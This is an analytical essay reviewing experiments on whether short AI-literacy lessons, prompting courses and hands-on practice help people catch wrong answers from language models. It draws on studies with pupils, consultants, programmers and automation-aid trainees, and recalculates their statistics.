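Laboratory experiments can measure detection directly, but they often include far more errors than people encounter at work. Bo and colleagues showed good and bad advice equally often in the logic task to see how people reacted to both. A high error rate is also practical, because at a rate of 5%, a test with 20 outputs would contain only one wrong output.

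The same course can raise or lower the share of correct decisions, depending on how many outputs are wrong. The employee in the invented example went from rejecting 40% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones to rejecting 60% and 20%. If half of the outputs are wrong, correct decisions rise from 65% to 70%. If 5% are wrong, they fall from 87.5% to 79%. Reporting d′ and c avoids this problem because neither is calculated from the error rate. Both may still change with it, though, since people may become less suspicious or less attentive when errors are rare.

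Participants may also guess the study's purpose. Someone who is given ten answers to judge right after a lesson on hallucinations will suspect that some are wrong. A comparison group that watched a video about something else has less reason to suspect this, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the hint rather than from what the lesson taught. People at work get no such hint, and Blanchard and colleagues note that people busy with a task seldom stop to judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. Researchers can reduce the problem by planting errors in a task that seems to be about something else.

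Many experiments give people no way to check the model's output. Bo and colleagues chose questions that a search engine would not answer, to prevent cheating. This tests judgement alone and excludes verification, which may be what a course teaches best. A lesson that persuaded people to open every cited source could show no benefit in such an experiment and still work well in an office. The same researchers made participants answer each question before seeing the advice, to keep them engaged. An office worker who asks the model first has not done that thinking and may be easier to mislead.

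Another difficulty is measuring whether an effect lasts. The median participant in Bo and colleagues' experiment finished in under ten minutes. The researchers doubted that a permanent disclaimer would keep its effect, because people learn to ignore a warning that is always there. Lessons may fade too, and a test taken minutes after a lesson can't show whether it still helps an employee using a chatbot three months later.

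Finally, people in these experiments have usually agreed to take part. Bo and colleagues paid their participants $1.28, plus a bonus of up to 26 cents for correct answers. Results from such volunteers may not hold for employees who are required to take a lesson.

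## Does explaining how models fail help people reject wrong answers?

The cheapest way for an employer to meet the European Commission's minimum for AI literacy is to give staff a short text or video on how language models work and where they go wrong. A 2021 study of clinicians by Jacobs and colleagues, cited in Puppart and Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), gives some reason to expect this to help. Clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation than those who said they were "extremely familiar" with it. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the figure doesn't separate good recommendations from bad ones.

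Randomised trials avoid the first problem by assigning the explanation at random. But they also rely on volunteers, so they can't show the effect of making the explanation mandatory.

### A short text and eight puzzles

Puppart and Aru ran their trial in October 2024 with Estonian pupils in their final year of school. Ten of the 72 schools they invited took part, and they analysed the answers of 36 pupils. Nineteen of these pupils had read a text about how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write prompts, and what kinds of mistakes to expect, including faulty logic and invented facts. The text included screenshots of real examples. It also explained that errors are hard to notice, because ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong and may explain quantum physics correctly before failing at a simple logic problem. The other 17 pupils read only the introduction, which described what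 ChatGPT is good at. The first group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, and the second group 0.9 minutes.

All the pupils then tackled eight puzzles from a mathematics competition, at a level meant for children four or five years younger. With each puzzle they saw a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model current at the time. Four answers were right and four were wrong. For the wrong answers, the researchers found puzzles that the model had failed to solve, rather than making up errors. Pupils decided whether to use each answer, and those who declined it chose from four alternatives.

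A careful reader could have spotted some of the mistakes without solving the puzzles. In a puzzle about weighing objects on a faulty scale, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted the answer. In another, about four people aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, ChatGPT used an age of 6, which was not on the list, and 21 pupils accepted the answer.

| | Full text (19 pupils) | Introduction only (17 pupils) |
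|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Right answers rejected | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |
| Correct decisions | 57.2% | 62.5% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Response threshold, c | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The full text had no statistically significant effect on how many wrong answers pupils accepted, but it significantly increased how many right answers they rejected (p = 0.025). For the wrong answers, Puppart and Aru report p = 0.236, which matches a one-sided test (one that looks for a difference in only one direction). A two-sided test, which matches their figure for the right answers, gives about 0.47, so the difference is not significant on either test.

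Puppart and Aru did not calculate d′ or c, so the values in the table are rough estimates from their group averages, using the usual formulas. These estimates suggest that the text made pupils more willing to reject answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and perhaps worse. The sample is tiny, however. Even if every decision is treated as independent, the standard error of the difference in d′ is about 0.3, nearly as large as the difference, so the apparent loss of discrimination could easily be chance.

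### Why did pupils reject more right answers?

It remains plausible that the text simply put pupils off ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this because a general aversion should also have made pupils accept fewer wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers did fall, by about seven percentage points, and with so few pupils the true effect could be much larger. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. A fall of 18 points, which would match the change for right answers, is well within that range. The interval also weakens the researchers' suggestion that a larger study would probably not find a large benefit.

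Some pupils may have rejected an answer without believing it was wrong. The question on the screen was whether they used ChatGPT's recommendation, and the full text ended with a reminder that ChatGPT is "a tool, not a replacement for thinking". A pupil who followed this reminder might have rejected an answer to work on the puzzle alone. The comparison group had just read about ChatGPT's strengths but not its weaknesses, which may have made them more likely to accept its answers than pupils who had read nothing.

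Pupils also had little chance to use the text's practical advice, which was to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and check facts in other sources. They had only a screenshot, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT anything, and looking up facts is not much help with a logic puzzle.

Pupils who rightly rejected an answer often failed to replace it with a correct one, and suspicion is less useful to people who can't do the task themselves. The two groups together rejected 69 wrong answers but then chose the right one in only 22 cases. In a puzzle about two people with inaccurate clocks, 18 pupils rejected ChatGPT's answer but only one found the correct time.

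Pupils who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works than the other group did (an average rating of 3.37 out of 4, against 2.77). They also felt better informed about how to use it wisely, but not significantly better informed about its limits and risks (2.95 against 2.77), although much of the text was about them. Puppart and Aru suggest that pupils may have known about these already. If so, the text may have taught them little about the subject that should matter most for detection, and employees who have already heard that chatbots make things up may gain just as little from hearing it again.

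The text did not make pupils take longer over their decisions either. They averaged 1.56 minutes on each, against 1.64 minutes in the comparison group. Puppart and Aru link over-reliance to fast thinking, because pupils who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them. However, pupils who spent longer on the right answers also rejected more of those. Slower pupils seem to have been more inclined to reject both right and wrong answers, which is not evidence that they were better at telling them apart.

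The researchers excluded five pupils, about a fifth of those who received the full text, who had gone through it in under 30 seconds even though they had chosen to take part. An employer with a compulsory course would have to count such people, because the course is meant to reach them too. Excluding them also makes the two groups harder to compare, because pupils who rushed in the other group probably stayed in, as their text took less than a minute anyway.

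### Earlier studies with better results

Two earlier studies found that a short text could reduce over-reliance. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, examined what people do when a model is given data unlike its training data. Models tend to do worse on such data, and according to Puppart and Aru, a short text warning people of this significantly reduced over-reliance.

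In *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI*, Morrill and Noetel (2023) tested a five-minute text, about as long as the Estonian one. Puppart and Aru report that the text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is more impressive than a fall in over-reliance alone, because extra suspicion could not have reduced both.

The kind of AI used may explain part of the conflict. Puppart and Aru point out that the earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as a language model. Someone who meets an unfamiliar system in an experiment knows little about it beyond what the researchers say, while a pupil who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year already has an opinion that a few minutes of reading may not change much.

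The studies also differed in their participants and tasks. Morrill and Noetel studied university students, whereas the Estonian participants were school pupils, many of whom could not solve the puzzles they were given. Chiang and Yin gave a more specific warning, about one condition under which models become less reliable. One of the studies had 36 pupils, so chance could also explain much of the disagreement.

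Another early trial suggests that training can have opposite effects on different people even when the average doesn't change. Gadiraju and colleagues (2023) gave some of their 249 participants a tutorial that revealed how AI advice can fail. On average, it changed neither how much people relied on the AI nor how well they did. It helped people who had overrated their own ability but harmed those who had underrated it, and a compulsory course would give both groups the same lesson. The harm makes sense because people who underrate their ability still have good reason to use some help, and a lesson on the AI's failings may discourage them from using it.

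### Warnings about error rates

A warning seems to work better when people can easily see the right answer for themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples and had to say whether each had more dark or light cells. In an earlier study with this kind of task, the two researchers had found that people did well without help, but that a simulated AI could lead them into obvious mistakes, always in the same direction. People kept making these mistakes after the AI was gone.

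In the first of three experiments, 175 university students classified 60 samples with an AI's suggestions and 25 without them. One group read beforehand that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another read that it was right 80% of the time, and a third received no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but students who read the error rate were less likely to follow wrong suggestions or pick up the AI's bias.

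The second experiment, with 198 people, tested a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased. This also reduced how much bias people picked up. The warning contained no number, which is useful because an employer may not know a chatbot's error rate in a particular job. Vicente and Matute cite less favourable results from Kim and Song on the wording of numbers. People in that study accepted fewer of an AI's recommendations if they had seen any figure for its performance, but it made no difference whether the figure was an error rate of 20% or an accuracy of 80%.

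In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the warning offered some protection against a flawed AI, but people did better without the AI. Those who received both the warning and the AI's suggestions made more errors than the 78 people who saw the same warning but classified the samples without AI.

A suspicious participant in these experiments could recognise an error within seconds by looking at the picture again, but the Estonian pupils had to solve a puzzle to be sure. Much office work is more like the puzzles, since checking a legal argument or a market forecast takes time and skill. Vicente and Matute also note that in earlier research, telling people about a system's errors might make them check more, but did not clearly protect their decisions from wrong advice.

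### Knowing which questions not to ask

A lesson can also help people avoid false outputs by teaching them which questions not to ask a model. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested this idea with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw a set of images, and a third saw neither. All three groups then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to use ChatGPT in seven situations.

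The researchers classed three of these situations as higher risk: asking for advice about a particular treatment, asking what a blood test result means, and asking whether symptoms call for a doctor. The average rating for these was 3.12 in the group without a lesson, 2.69 in the group with images and 2.42 in the group with the animation. Ratings for the lower-risk questions, such as asking for general information about an illness, hardly differed between the groups. The lesson therefore made people warier of ChatGPT specifically for the higher-risk questions.

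The animation also lowered trust in ChatGPT and raised scores on a five-point knowledge test (4.13, compared with 3.14 in the group without a lesson). But nobody in the trial had to judge an answer. Someone who has learned not to ask about a blood test may be no better at noticing a wrong statement about diabetes in an answer to a question they consider safe. Ayre and colleagues wrote the knowledge test themselves, and they acknowledge that it had not been validated and that people may not act on their intentions.

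The trial resembled compulsory training in two ways. The invitations did not reveal the subject, so participants had not signed up for a lesson about AI, and those who received the lesson had to spend a set amount of time on it. The researchers doubt that people would pay as much attention to the same material on social media, which is a point in favour of requiring a course. However, the participants had volunteered for a survey panel and could expect a reward.

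### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, gave people a more active explanation through LLMimic, a tutorial in which participants play a language model in training. They first choose likely next words, then imitate example answers, and finally pick whichever of two answers would earn a higher reward. They see their score change after each choice and read short explanations of ideas such as hallucination. In December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to this tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

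People who had played the role of the model in the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards than those who had watched the video, with averages of 55.2 and 51.4 out of 70. Self-ratings are a poor measure of ability, so the second part of the experiment is more informative. Each participant talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to the charity Save the Children, hand over money for no particular reason, or book a featured hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video. If half of the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, where 1 means no effect, so the result is barely significant.

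A fall in persuasion doesn't show that people got better at detecting false outputs, because donating to Save the Children isn't a mistake, and neither is booking a hotel that suits the traveller. A fall across all three situations might mean that people had become harder to persuade of anything. Fan and colleagues see signs that the effect was more selective. Among the people who did pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($71.81 on average, against $62.54) and less to the chatbot that asked for money without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so they don't compare the full randomised groups.

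The tutorial doesn't seem to have worked by reducing trust in AI, since trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because the history video also discussed AI's limitations. In the hotel task, tutorial participants rated the chatbot as more ethical than the others did. LLMimic also contained examples of manipulation and had players choose persuasive messages, so participants' lower odds of being persuaded may come from that material and not from learning how developers train a model.

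### When can an explanation improve discrimination?

A general explanation of how models fail can make people feel better informed, and sometimes makes them more suspicious. They probably get better at telling wrong answers from right ones only if the explanation helps them work out which outputs to suspect.

In a made-up example, an employee uses a model to find 50 citations, of which 20 are false, and to make 50 spelling corrections, of which 2 are wrong. At first the employee can't tell where the errors are and rejects half of the right outputs and half of the wrong ones, so d′ is 0. After learning that models invent sources but rarely misspell words, the employee rejects every citation and accepts every correction. This rejects 20 of the 22 wrong outputs (91%) and 30 of the 78 right ones (38%), which gives a d′ of about 1.6. The employee sorts outputs much better but still can't tell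 a false citation from a correct one. If they check the citations instead of rejecting them all, they can keep the 30 correct ones.

The Estonian text could not help in this way. It included a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes in mathematical and logical reasoning, but all eight puzzles required such reasoning, so the warning applied equally to the right and the wrong answers. It gave pupils who believed it a reason to be more suspicious of every answer, but no way to tell which ones were wrong. A test that also included tasks ChatGPT did reliably well would have been fairer to the text. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also describe the tasks at which language models are reliable.

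Such advice can go out of date. Ayre and colleagues based their lesson on what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024, and note that it can now draw on real sources. An employee who relies on an old list of weaknesses may waste time checking outputs that are now reliable and miss new kinds of error. An employer who repeats the same video every year would need to review its examples whenever the company changes models.

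Even an up-to-date list of ways models fail doesn't help someone choose between two citations that look equally convincing. They need to know how to check them, and may need practice. Clerc and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils a two-hour workshop with an explanation and a practical part. Pupils who attended later solved more problems correctly with AI than those who had not.

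## Does learning to use AI tools make people better at catching their errors?

Velasco and colleagues observed that companies train people mainly to be productive with AI, but people who learn to use a tool well might also learn where it goes wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that can test this, conducted in 2023 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm.

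The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering (how to word requests to a model). GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time. About half of the consultants in each group worked on a business case designed to make GPT-4 fail. They had up to an hour to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Given the instructions and all the material, GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand.

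| | No AI (129 people) | GPT-4 (119) | GPT-4 and overview (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time spent | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Clarity and persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Consultants with GPT-4 did clearly worse than those without it. It is less certain that the overview worsened their performance further. Those who received it did 10.6 percentage points worse than those who had GPT-4 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (the p-value was between 0.08 and 0.10, depending on what else the researchers controlled for). A 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published percentages, runs from about 1 point in the overview's favour to about 22 points against it. The overview may therefore have done no harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much on this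 case.

### What the overview taught

The overview consisted of videos and documents that explained and illustrated effective ways to use GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues do not mention a warning about errors, though the overview may have included one. Its purpose was to help people use the tool, and it had some success at this.

The other half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4 better, such as thinking up a new shoe and writing a press release for it. Graders gave the work an average of 4.38 out of 10 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the overview. The small difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant. Experts in shoe design also scored the overview group higher, although that difference was borderline significant. A firm that tested the overview only on these tasks would have concluded that it helped.

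### Why did GPT-4 mislead the consultants?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues think that the consultants relied on GPT-4 too much. They describe its abilities as a "jagged frontier" because it can do one task well and fail at another that looks no harder to a person. Consultants therefore had little way of knowing in advance that they should do the brand case themselves. They add that generative AI can be persuasive, which makes over-reliance more likely.

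Low stakes are an unlikely explanation, because the consultants could earn recognition that counted towards their annual bonuses, and the worst 5% of performers lost that recognition.

These explanations concern access to GPT-4, and the paper doesn't separately explain the overview's effect. The overview may have made people more confident in the model and so less inclined to read the interviews closely. Consistent with this, the overview group finished the case almost five minutes sooner than the other AI group, a statistically significant difference, but was no faster on the shoe tasks. However, people who accept a model's answer also finish sooner, so the shorter time could be a result of over-reliance rather than a cause. The paper reports no measure of confidence that could show which explanation is right.

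The overview group's recommendations were also slightly more polished than the other AI group's, but the difference was not significant. Graders scored the recommendations for clarity and persuasiveness without knowing which brand was correct. They scored wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 well over a point higher than wrong ones written without it. Even a manager who has never used the model therefore has less reason to suspect such a recommendation.

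### What an old model can still show

Newer models have replaced GPT-4, and a current one might well solve the brand case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect AI to become capable of more tasks as new models appear. The percentages therefore do not show how consultants would do with today's tools. The design is still useful because it randomly assigns people to receive either the tool with training or the tool alone, then tests them on a task where the tool fails. Another firm could repeat it with a current model and a case that this model gets wrong.

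The results come from one case, in which a consultant who ignored everything GPT-4 wrote would have done well. Nobody had a chance to reject a correct recommendation by mistake. The figures therefore can't show whether the overview made people worse at recognising errors or just more willing to accept whatever GPT-4 wrote. Giving each person two cases, one that GPT-4 got right and one that it got wrong, would have begun to distinguish these two explanations.

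The experiment also doesn't show what effect a training requirement has, because the consultants had volunteered for the study. They didn't choose whether to receive the overview, though, and in that respect they were like employees whose manager puts them on a course.

### Do people who know more about AI catch more errors?

A short overview may not be enough to make anyone knowledgeable about AI. Researchers have also asked whether people who already know more about it are harder to mislead.

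Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, asked 432 students on computing-related courses what 14 short Python programs would output. A chatbot recommended an answer to each problem and explained its reasoning. Six of the 14 recommendations contained deliberate errors. The students accepted 86% of the wrong recommendations and rejected only 2% of the right ones. These averages give a d′ of roughly 0.9, which means the students had some ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and a c of about 1.5, which means they rejected a recommendation only when they were very suspicious of it.

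Students who rated their own AI literacy more highly did not handle a noticeably larger share of recommendations correctly (a correlation of 0.03). They also trusted the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of 0.15). Self-rated programming knowledge did not help either, which is surprising in a programming task and suggests that students judged their own skills poorly.

There was a small exception among students who had little trust in the chatbot. According to the researchers' model, when two students both trusted it one standard deviation less than average, a student with literacy one standard deviation higher than the other's handled about 2 percentage points more of the recommendations correctly, or a quarter of a problem out of 14. Among students with high trust, this advantage disappeared. Pitts and colleagues measured trust after the task, when students who had noticed errors would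 already have lost some of it, so the result doesn't show that literacy helps only people who are already wary.

### Knowing more and judging oneself worse

Another study linked knowledge of AI to a different problem. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 adults in the United States to solve 20 logic problems from the law school admission test. For each problem, participants had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once before answering. They solved an average of 12.98 problems, more than the 9.45 averaged by 3,543 people without AI in an earlier study, but slightly fewer than the 13.65 ChatGPT averaged alone.

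The participants thought they had done much better, estimating that they had solved 16.50. They also rated their technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI on a 31-question scale. People who rated their technical understanding and critical appraisal more highly were more confident in their answers but judged their performance less accurately. The result for critical appraisal is striking because that part of the scale concerns judging AI carefully.

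The more literate participants were more confident, but they don't seem to have solved more problems. Self-rated technical understanding averaged 3.75 among the 110 people with the lowest scores and 3.94 among the 22 with the highest, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of 1.6 in individual ratings.

Fernandes and colleagues measured how accurately people judged their own scores, not how often they rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers. But overestimating their scores could make people less likely to check their answers. Someone who believes that three or four of 20 answers are wrong has less reason to recheck them than someone who knows that seven are.

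Participants overestimated how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would solve on its own, and they overestimated by more after using it. Their average estimate was 16.54 before they started and 17.74 after they had used it on all 20. Practice with a tool may therefore increase people's confidence in it without teaching them how often it makes errors.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggested that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT. This is plausible, since explaining how ChatGPT works did little to help the Estonian pupils.

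### Programmers and invented column names

The most favourable evidence for AI literacy comes from programmers. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-literate programmers took less of a coding assistant's advice, especially when it was bad, but were also warier of good advice.

Under the study's protocol, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, each participant writes code for three tasks. After each attempt, the participant sees code for the same task from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and can revise their own. They then learn how many automated tests their code and Copilot's passed. In the second task, half the participants see code containing invented names. One task, for example, is to remove incomplete rows from a table, and the faulty code refers to columns called "Location", "Industry" and "Sector", which the table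 doesn't have. Copilot could not see the data file, so it guessed likely names.

The researchers measure how far people follow the advice with a statistic called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (difference between first and final code) ÷ (difference between first code and Copilot's code)

The weight is 0 for someone who keeps their first attempt unchanged and 1 for someone who adopts all of Copilot's code. If Copilot's code differs from a programmer's first attempt by 40 characters and the final version differs from that first attempt by 10, the weight is 0.25. The protocol averages this with two other measures of how much the code has changed, one based on the words used and the other on meaning.

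OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the finished study, gives the results for 542 American programmers. Programmers took 3.5% less advice for each additional standard deviation of AI literacy. Those given bad advice took only 5.6% less of it than those given good advice. In the next task, where everyone received good advice, those who had just seen bad advice took 9.4% less than the others, so one error had led many of them to under-rely on the advice.

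A low weight of advice is also an imperfect sign that someone has caught an error. A programmer who copied Copilot's code but deleted the three invented columns would score close to 1 despite fixing the error. Another who ignored the advice out of habit would score 0 without noticing anything wrong.

OwnYourAI reports that AI-literate programmers were better at explaining why Copilot had failed. They more often pointed to the missing information about column names, while less literate programmers tended to blame Copilot's general competence. But participants gave these explanations after seeing Copilot's test results, so they already knew it had failed, which made their task easier than finding an error they didn't know about.

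### Why these correlations can't show what training does

Leffrang and colleagues randomly assigned good and bad advice, but they could not randomly assign literacy. Participants already differed in how much they had, as they did in the studies by Pitts and Fernandes. People who know a lot about AI may also be younger, keener on technology or better at programming, and any of these could affect how they respond to advice. The protocol adjusts for coding skill, age, trust and several other differences, but it cannot adjust for unmeasured ones.

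Catching an error can also lead people to become more AI-literate. For example, a programmer who has wasted an afternoon on a column name that a coding assistant made up may then read about how these assistants work.

Self-ratings are also a problem because someone who overestimates their abilities will probably claim both to understand AI and to have solved 17 problems out of 20. This tendency may partly explain the link that Fernandes and colleagues found between AI literacy and poor self-assessment. If so, the link wouldn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

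A course can help everyone catch more errors while the correlation between self-rated AI literacy and error detection stays negative. In a made-up example, the AI enthusiasts in an office rate their AI literacy at 5 out of 7 and catch 30% of a model's errors, while their cautious colleagues rate theirs at 3 and catch 50%. A course then raises everyone's rating by one point and everyone's catch rate by ten percentage points. The enthusiasts still rate themselves higher (6 versus 4) and catch fewer errors (40% versus 60%).

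In an experiment by Pinski and colleagues (2023), which *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* cites, people who read instructions containing knowledge about AI handed over more decisions to it, by 14.1 percentage points. The AI-literate programmers, by contrast, took less advice from AI. The AI in the experiment mostly helped people, so relying on it more was probably sensible. But because the two results differ, nobody can predict from the programmers' lower reliance whether a lesson would make people rely on AI more or less.

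### Why prompting and checking can come apart

Writing a good prompt requires knowing what to tell the model, while checking its answer requires knowing, or finding out, what the right answer is. The brand case shows how different these can be. Its designers expected GPT-4 to fail without extensive guidance, so a good enough prompt might have prevented this. But to write that prompt, a consultant would first have had to notice which details in the interviews mattered, and general advice on prompting couldn't have told them which. A consultant who had noticed those details could also have seen that GPT-4's recommendation was wrong.

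Prompting skill can still prevent some errors from reaching a finished document. A programmer who understands that Copilot doesn't have access to the data file can include the real column names in the request, so Copilot doesn't have to guess them. The model then makes fewer errors, but the programmer is no better at recognising the ones that remain. An employer who saw fewer mistakes after a prompting course might easily conclude that staff had become better at detecting them.

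People also get more feedback on their prompting than on their error-checking. If a new prompt produces a clearer or more detailed answer, the user sees the improvement immediately and learns to write similar prompts. If the user misses an error in the answer, they get no sign that they missed it. Someone can therefore use a model every day for a year and become very good at prompting but learn little about how many errors they overlook. To learn that, they would need to practice on outputs with errors deliberately planted in them.

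## Does practice at checking outputs work better than explanation?

Practice at judging outputs probably improves detection more than explanation alone, but few experiments have compared the two, and the benefit may not extend to kinds of error that people haven't practised on. Such practice is uncommon. In medical schools, for example, most teaching about generative AI is conceptual or lecture-based, and students rarely learn to check outputs against clinical guidelines or research papers, according to *How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education* (2026).

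### A workshop for French pupils

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school with pupils aged 13 to 15. The workshop covered how language models produce text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why fluent answers still need checking. Pupils then discussed common problems in model outputs. In small groups, they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

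Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Pupils from other classes who hadn't attended the workshop did the same. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts were good, and three left out information the chatbot needed and tended to produce generic or incomplete answers. Pupils didn't know this. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own. After judging the chatbot's answer, they could ask a follow-up question before writing a final answer in their own words.

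| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Discrimination between good and poor prompts, d′ | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The workshop's clearest effect was on follow-up questions, which trained pupils asked about twice as often after accepting a poor prompt. The main analysis doesn't cover follow-up questions after good prompts, so trained pupils may have asked more questions regardless of how good the answer was.

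Whether the workshop improved pupils' judgement of prompts is less clear. Trained pupils accepted fewer poor prompts but also slightly fewer good ones, and the difference in how well pupils told the two apart (d′) was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This d′ does not measure how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they noticed.

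The researchers concluded that trained pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, because their verdicts depended more on whether the prompt had been good (p = 0.012). But the researchers did not collect the conversations, to protect pupils' privacy, so they never saw the answers pupils were judging. They relied on separate checks that good prompts generally produced good answers and poor prompts weak ones. The comparison also leaves out pupils who had rejected the suggested prompt, and more trained than untrained pupils had rejected the poor prompts.

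The gain in final scores was about one point out of 20. The researchers' test gave p = 0.04, but a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages and spreads runs from −0.2 to 2.4 points, so there may have been no gain.

The groups may also have differed from the start, because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not individual pupils at random. The two groups had similar views of AI beforehand, but the researchers did not measure their ability in science. The researchers also left out 27 pupils, roughly a quarter of the workshop group, who attended the workshop but missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. If these pupils were less keen or less able than their classmates, excluding them made the workshop look better than it was.

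Even without these problems, the study would show little about catching false outputs. The weak answers came from vague prompts, not deliberately planted errors. A follow-up question may well fix an incomplete answer, but it is less likely to expose an invented reference in reply to a precise question. Clerc and colleagues excluded checking against outside sources from the study. Because the comparison group had no lesson, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the practice and how much from the explanation.

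Whole classes attended the workshop during school hours, so the pupils were more like employees on a required course than most research participants are. But they and their parents had to consent, and no group was offered the workshop as an option, so the study can't show the effect of making it mandatory.

### Letting trainees see automation fail

Researchers can separate the effect of practice from the effect of explanation by explaining the risks to everyone and giving practice only to some. Psychologists in Berlin did this long before ChatGPT existed, using a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Participants had to deal with faults in the system, helped by an automated aid that raised an alarm when it detected a fault and suggested a diagnosis. They could check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

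People can make two kinds of mistake with such an aid. In an omission error, they overlook a fault because the aid raised no alarm. In a commission error, they follow a wrong diagnosis. Relying on a language model's wrong answer is a commission error, and missing a risk that the model left out of a contract summary is an omission error.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the idea with 24 people in 2008. Participants who saw an automated aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is only about five people, too few to show reliably whether the training had reduced such errors.

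Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, exposed trainees to missed alarms instead. They told all participants, who were engineering students, that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis. When the aid missed the first fault, 80% of those who had only received the warning overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had met missed alarms in training. For the second fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group seems to have learned from one failure during the test much of what the second group had learned in training.

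The training made no visible difference to commission errors. The wrong diagnosis was followed by 74% of participants, in nearly equal numbers from each group. With results from only 23 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers' earlier work had found the reverse pattern. People who had met wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to become careful about the particular function they have seen fail.

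A larger experiment tested whether seeing one wrong diagnosis protects people against the next. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, warned 88 engineering students to always cross-check the aid. Half of the students then saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of a working session. The aid diagnosed another 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving everyone a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis, 2 followed this one (4.5%), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20%).

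Among students in the longer, roughly two-hour session, those who had met an early failure looked at 97% of the readings needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others. Their checking stayed at this level even as their trust in the aid partly recovered. But checking wasn't always enough, since five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that could have shown it was wrong.

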